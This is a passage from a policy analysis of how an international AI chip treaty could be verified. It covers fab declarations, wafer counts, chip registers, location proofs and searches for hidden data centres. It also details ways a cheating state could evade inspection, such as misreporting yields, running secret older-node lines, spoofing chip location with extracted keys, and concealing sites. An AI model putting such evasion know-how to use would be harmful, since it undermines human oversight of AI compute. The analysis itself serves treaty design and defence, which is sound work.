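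Scott Alexander answered similar complaints about Plan A in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Chip factories, their customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, much as the makers and sellers of addictive medicines do. Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent and move the chip industry from average to among the most heavily regulated in America. He points out that the Trump administration introduced several comparable rules for chip exports in January 2026, and that hardly anyone called them tyranny.

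He concedes that Plan A has drawbacks. It would ban new AI models that anyone can download, and it might require a tax on phones and laptops if their combined computing power grew too much.

Alexander defends only tracked production. His comparison with medicines also fits a production cap, because the US government sets yearly quotas for the most tightly controlled ones, such as Adderall. But it gives no support for stopping production, because the medicine rules are meant to keep patients supplied.

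His reply is stronger on factories than on what happens inside data centres. The AI Futures Project's critic noted that Plan A would give inspectors physical access to most AI traffic. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, about 0.2% of today's stock, could serve consumers with a full guarantee that nobody stored their conversations. Kokotajlo answered that the plan would still work with much more private computing, and that most alternatives would allow worse surveillance. Another participant doubted that governments would keep the privacy rules, since they could agree to the same plan without those rules.

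Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty could help authoritarian governments but think an AI race would be worse. If a company built superintelligence and could control it, perhaps one to ten people would command the most powerful technology ever made. This argument is strong for people who expect superintelligence soon. To everyone else, the treaty means accepting a definite increase in government power to avoid a speculative increase in corporate power.

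A production stop would need less surveillance than Plan A, because inspectors could focus on a few fabs and would not have to read anyone's AI traffic. But nobody could buy new chips, so the companies that already owned most of the existing ones would face no new competitors and could charge whatever users would pay. Governments could require these companies to rent out part of their capacity at regulated prices, although officials would then have to decide who could rent it.

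## Checking compliance

A government that gives up new AI chips will want proof that its rivals have done the same. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from UN scientific advisers, lists computing power among the most promising things to check, because advanced AI requires it. Nobody has yet inspected AI chips under a treaty, so predictions about how well inspections would work are based on engineering estimates and experience with weapons inspections.

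Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight sets of proposals. They divide checking compliance into following new chips to monitored data centres, finding undeclared existing chips, and making sure that owners don't misuse the chips inspectors know about. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as AI needs less hardware, because small sites leave few traces.

### Declaring the factories

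*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) explains that nuclear inspections start with states declaring how much material they have and where. Under a chip treaty, each government would list its fabs, HBM plants, packaging lines and server assembly plants, along with their machines and monthly capacity. *Article VI* of If Anyone Builds It suggests tracking EUV machines as well.

The list of advanced fabs would be short. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen plants worldwide that could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Inspectors could already check the list against ASML's delivery and servicing records, satellite images and electricity use. An EUV machine missing from every declared fab would suggest a breach, as would a supposedly idle fab drawing full power.

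Inspectors would have to work inside chip plants, among some of the industry's most valuable trade secrets, because watching the exits would not be enough. Scher and colleagues point to the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors watch the exits of certain former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes x-ray any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. But a standard carrier of 25 finished wafers can hold about a thousand H100-class processors, and one person can lift it. If inspectors could not track a plant's AI chips, Scher and colleagues propose halting production there.

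### Reconciling wafers with chips

Once inside, inspectors would compare what goes into a fab with what comes out:

unaccounted wafers = wafers present at the start + wafers started − wafers shipped − wafers scrapped − wafers still in the fab

Fabs already number their wafers and log each step, so inspectors could do this calculation now. They would need new tools, such as sensors that they own and seal, mainly to detect falsified logs. They would also have to count the unfinished wafers, which amount to about three months of production at a leading-edge fab.

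A cap of 45 million H100-equivalents a year, the level used in the earlier estimates, shows how accurate the count would have to be. Suppose fabs start 90,000 accelerator wafers a month, each wafer has room for 60 processors, 70% of the processors work, and each working processor equals one H100. These are round assumptions, not measurements. Annual output is then:

90,000 × 12 × 60 × 0.70 = 45.4 million H100-equivalents

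The table shows how many could disappear each year without the inspectors noticing.

| Counting error | H100-equivalents missing in a year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,360,000 | Nine-tenths of the largest data centre of November 2026 |
| 1% | 454,000 | More than twice the chips in the largest AI supercomputer of March 2025 |
| 0.1% | 45,000 | One site that satellites would probably find |
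| 0.01% | 4,500 | One site that satellites would probably miss |

Pilz and colleagues say leading AI supercomputers have more than 100,000 chips. To keep the number of chips lost in a year below 100,000, inspectors would have to count to within about 0.2%.

It is easy to count wafers but hard to verify what share of the processors made on them work. A fab that reported a yield of 68% when the true figure was 70% could hide about 1.3 million good processors by recording them as scrap. Yields vary by more than two percentage points as engineers fix problems, so the false figure would look normal. Inspectors could avoid relying on the reported yield by also counting the rejects, about 19 million a year in this example, and watching the fab destroy them. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for chips already in use, under which a broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified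 its destruction.

Memory supply provides a second check, because Nvidia's current packages use about four HBM stacks for each large processor die. Anyone who diverted 454,000 processors would also need about 1.8 million stacks. If separate teams kept records at the fabs, memory plants and packaging lines, a cheater would have to falsify all three sets of records by matching amounts.

Over a year, random counting errors partly cancel out, while steady theft adds up. If each monthly count were off by a random 1%, or about 38,000 chips, the annual total would typically be off by about 131,000. Stealing 1% every month would leave a gap of 454,000, which would probably stand out. But a method that always counted slightly too low would produce the same gap without any theft, so officials would have to determine whether the cause was an accounting error or a secret project.

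Nuclear inspectors face a harder version of this problem at plants that extract plutonium from used fuel. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error there would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for because they are separate objects that inspectors can number.

### Testing chips against the limit

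A generation limit or a cap on computing power also requires inspectors to know how well each chip performs. They could time a sample of chips on standard matrix multiplications at their highest stable clock speed, x-ray the packages to count the memory stacks, and take a few chips apart to photograph the matrix units, all of which laboratories can do today.

Random sampling keeps inspection manageable. If 1% of a factory's output were of a forbidden design, a sample of 300 chips would include at least one forbidden chip about 95% of the time. At 0.1%, inspectors would need about 3,000 chips for the same chance of finding one. The samples must come from the factory's whole output, not from a tray the factory has chosen.

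A chip with more matrix units than its maker declared would be a warning sign, though not always proof of cheating. Chip designers routinely include spare units because some will have defects. Nvidia's full H100 design, for example, has 144 processor cores, but the chips Nvidia sells have at most 132 switched on. Inspectors would need to know whether an owner could turn the rest back on, and no standard test for that exists yet.

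Approving designs in advance would reduce the need for testing. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists inspections to check that fabs make only authorised designs. Each design needs its own set of lithography masks, so inspectors could seal the approved sets between production runs and look for any they didn't recognise. Comparing a mask with a design file would expose a company's secrets, so software that could confirm a match without showing the design would help.

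### Registering and following each chip

Each finished chip would then get an entry in a register. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chip. Inspectors would approve each transfer and could travel with the shipment. A gap in the numbers, a number that appeared in two places, or a working chip with no entry would reveal a problem.

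Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale, from ready to use to speculative, and puts chip registers on the second step, meaning they need engineering work but no new science. A printed serial number is easy to copy, so a reliable register would use something inside the chip, such as the secret key Nvidia already builds into each H100. Another method would identify a chip by tiny random differences left by manufacturing, but it needs more research.

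Chips could also help prove their location. A trusted server sends the chip a puzzle that can be solved only with the chip's secret key, and times the answer. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and the signal must go there and back, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away. This could show that a chip had left a region, but not that it had moved to the next building. Ansari reports an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

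In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a MIRI study, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They think current chips need better protection before governments rely on them to verify location. Until then, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

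### Counting the existing chips

The register would also have to include the chips sold before the treaty. Inspectors could start with makers' sales records. Nvidia, for example, has disclosed that it shipped four million Hopper GPUs (the H100's generation) and three million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025, and Epoch AI used these figures to check its own estimates. Inspectors would compare such totals with what owners declared, then visit the sites. They should look more closely at any data centre that used much more electricity than its declared chips could need.

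Scher and colleagues would give governments 120 days to declare their chips and move them to monitored sites. *If Anyone Builds It* also describes a staged version, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents due in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. Staging would help inspectors who were still hiring, but it would give cheats more time to hide small sites.

Monitoring the large sites looks manageable. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325. That range includes many that do no AI work, though the estimate probably missed some data centres. For comparison, the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities.

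The most optimistic estimate for this step comes from the Plan A planners, who estimate that the United States and China could account for 98.5% of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that the estimate relies on company records and on the biggest data centres being too large to hide. It also assumes that both governments order their companies to cooperate.

The detailed estimate behind the plan is less reassuring than the 98.5% figure suggests. The planners estimate that if China began diverting chips a year before the deal, it could keep between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (their 80% range) without giving the United States clear evidence. This assumes competent American enforcement. Astral Codex Ten treats the hidden share as a percentage of China's own chips, but the estimate is a percentage of the world's total. If China had 8% of that total, as Plan A assumes,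 1.4% would be about a sixth of China's computing power.

Outsiders working from public records have traced much less. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest were in China, and the other 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of this remainder, but about a million chips, or 5% of the total, might still be missing. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location. Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15% of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

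Governments could demand records that researchers can't see, so they should do better than 78%. Smuggled chips would be harder to find, since their sales records show the wrong buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, or roughly 1.5% to 8% of all those sold by then. Even the low estimate would use up Plan A's allowance, unless China's government found the chips and declared them. Legal sales have since grown rapidly, so smuggled chips are now a smaller share of the total.

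If inspectors missed 1.5% of the estimated 53 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, about 800,000 would be unaccounted for. Linked together, those chips could reach the training limit in MIRI's draft treaty in less than an hour.

### Looking for undeclared sites

Inspectors would therefore have to search for undeclared data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how visible data centres of different sizes would be if their owners made no effort to hide them.

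| H100-equivalents | Power (megawatts) | Cooling visible from outside | Chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | Very large cooling plant | High |
| 10,000 | 10 | Cooling towers, unusual for so small a building | Fairly high |
| 1,000 | 1 | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Uncertain |
| 100 | 0.1 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Low |

A program that recognises data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its test and missed all four below that size. Four is a small sample, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than public researchers. Still, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government actively concealed it.

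Electricity records are of limited help in finding AI chips, because cryptocurrency mines, paper mills and cold stores draw steady power day and night, just as a 10-megawatt AI site does. Ansari found no published study of how often a search based on power use would raise false alarms.

People may be the best source of information about compliance. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology, to work well. They also recommend focusing on chips instead of buildings, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many small sites.

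Inspectors can prove cheating by finding a secret data centre, but they can never prove that there are none left to find. Harack and colleagues (2025), in the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance*, identify this as one of the main difficulties in checking AI agreements. They also discuss the conflict between openness and security, since an inspection that reassures a rival may give away secrets. They still think verification may be workable.

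Satellites and intelligence agencies belong to individual countries, and some past arms treaties forbade interference with their surveillance. AMC Insights (2026), published at Uppsala University, found ten such clauses, all in agreements between two parties. It recommends neutral inspectors for a treaty with many members, because mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate and governments could more easily dismiss a rival's findings as political. A chip treaty could use neutral inspectors and draw on national intelligence to decide where to send them.

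### Hiding a fab or a data centre

A leading-edge fab is much harder to hide than a data centre, and Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret fab infeasible today. An undeclared cleanroom under construction, or an order for EUV parts that matched no known machine, would reveal the fab long before it made a chip.

A fab with older machines is a more realistic risk, because many legitimate plants use deep-ultraviolet lithography. A government could operate such a plant openly and hide only what part of it made. At the yield reported for SMIC in early 2025, each wafer produces about 16 Ascend 910Cs, together equivalent to about 13 H100s. A secret line that processed 1,000 wafers a month would make about 156,000 H100-equivalents a year. It would also need 1.5 million HBM stacks a year, three-quarters of what SemiAnalysis expected China's main memory maker to produce in 2026. Unexplained memory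 purchases might reveal the line sooner than a search of every old fab.

Data centres are the easiest facilities to hide because they can be small and need no rare machinery once the chips have arrived. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) concludes that hidden data centres are less likely to be underwater than underground or disguised as other industry, because large training runs need constant repairs, which are very difficult underwater. Satellites would have the best chance of spotting an underwater site during construction or maintenance, and inspectors could track cable-laying ships by their transponders.

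### Stops, caps and rules on use

A production stop is easier to check than a cap because the permitted number is zero. A single newly made accelerator is evidence of a breach, so inspectors don't have to estimate yields or argue about a 1% error. They could seal packaging lines that handle only AI chips, and Ansari notes that satellite images and electricity data can confirm that a whole fab has shut. But most fabs would stay open to make phone and laptop chips, so *If Anyone Builds It* accepts that even a complete ban would require some monitoring inside them. Inspectors would also need a complete register of existing chips, or a cheat could pass off a new chip as an old one.

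A cap allows some accelerators, so finding one does not by itself prove a violation. Inspectors have to keep a full account of the chips and redo it every month. A generation limit without a cap requires less counting, but someone has to test every new design and decide how to treat features that the limit doesn't mention.

Rules on how people use chips are the hardest to check, because counting chips doesn't show how they are used. Article VII of *If Anyone Builds It* presents a choice between making sure the chips don't exist and monitoring their use.

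Inspectors could watch chips in several ways, each with a serious weakness:

- **Classifying the work.** Software can recognise AI training from a data centre's power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy when the operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators trying to fool it.
- **Repeating samples.** Inspectors could rerun some of the declared work and compare the results. Both sides would have to trust the computer that did this not to leak their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call a tall order.
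- **Restricting connections.** Scher and Thiergart suggest letting groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely but allowing very little data in or out. At 10 megabytes a second, sending a full update for a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take 28 hours, while text answers would still get through. Developers can compress the updates or send them less often, so this would slow training without ruling it out.
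- **Metering the chip.** A counter inside each chip could record how many operations it performs. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, then another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. If work began now, the meters would be in wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Adding equipment to existing chips might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one type of secure monitoring processor in less than two years, then fit it to chips already in data centres. The processor would sit beside the AI chip in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with the case.

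Ansari concludes that on-chip meters, cryptographic records of training and built-in off switches are the mechanisms treaties need most and also the least mature. That is a serious problem for Plan A and MIRI's limits on training, which both depend on knowing what chips are doing. It matters much less for a production limit, which can be checked through physical inspections that Ansari rates as ready to use.

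Scher and Thiergart find that most of the methods they studied need years of research, but that governments willing to admit inspectors could often do without those methods. If inspectors cannot tell what a group of chips is doing, Scher and colleagues would require the owner to switch the chips off. Inspectors can confirm with a power meter that the chips are off.
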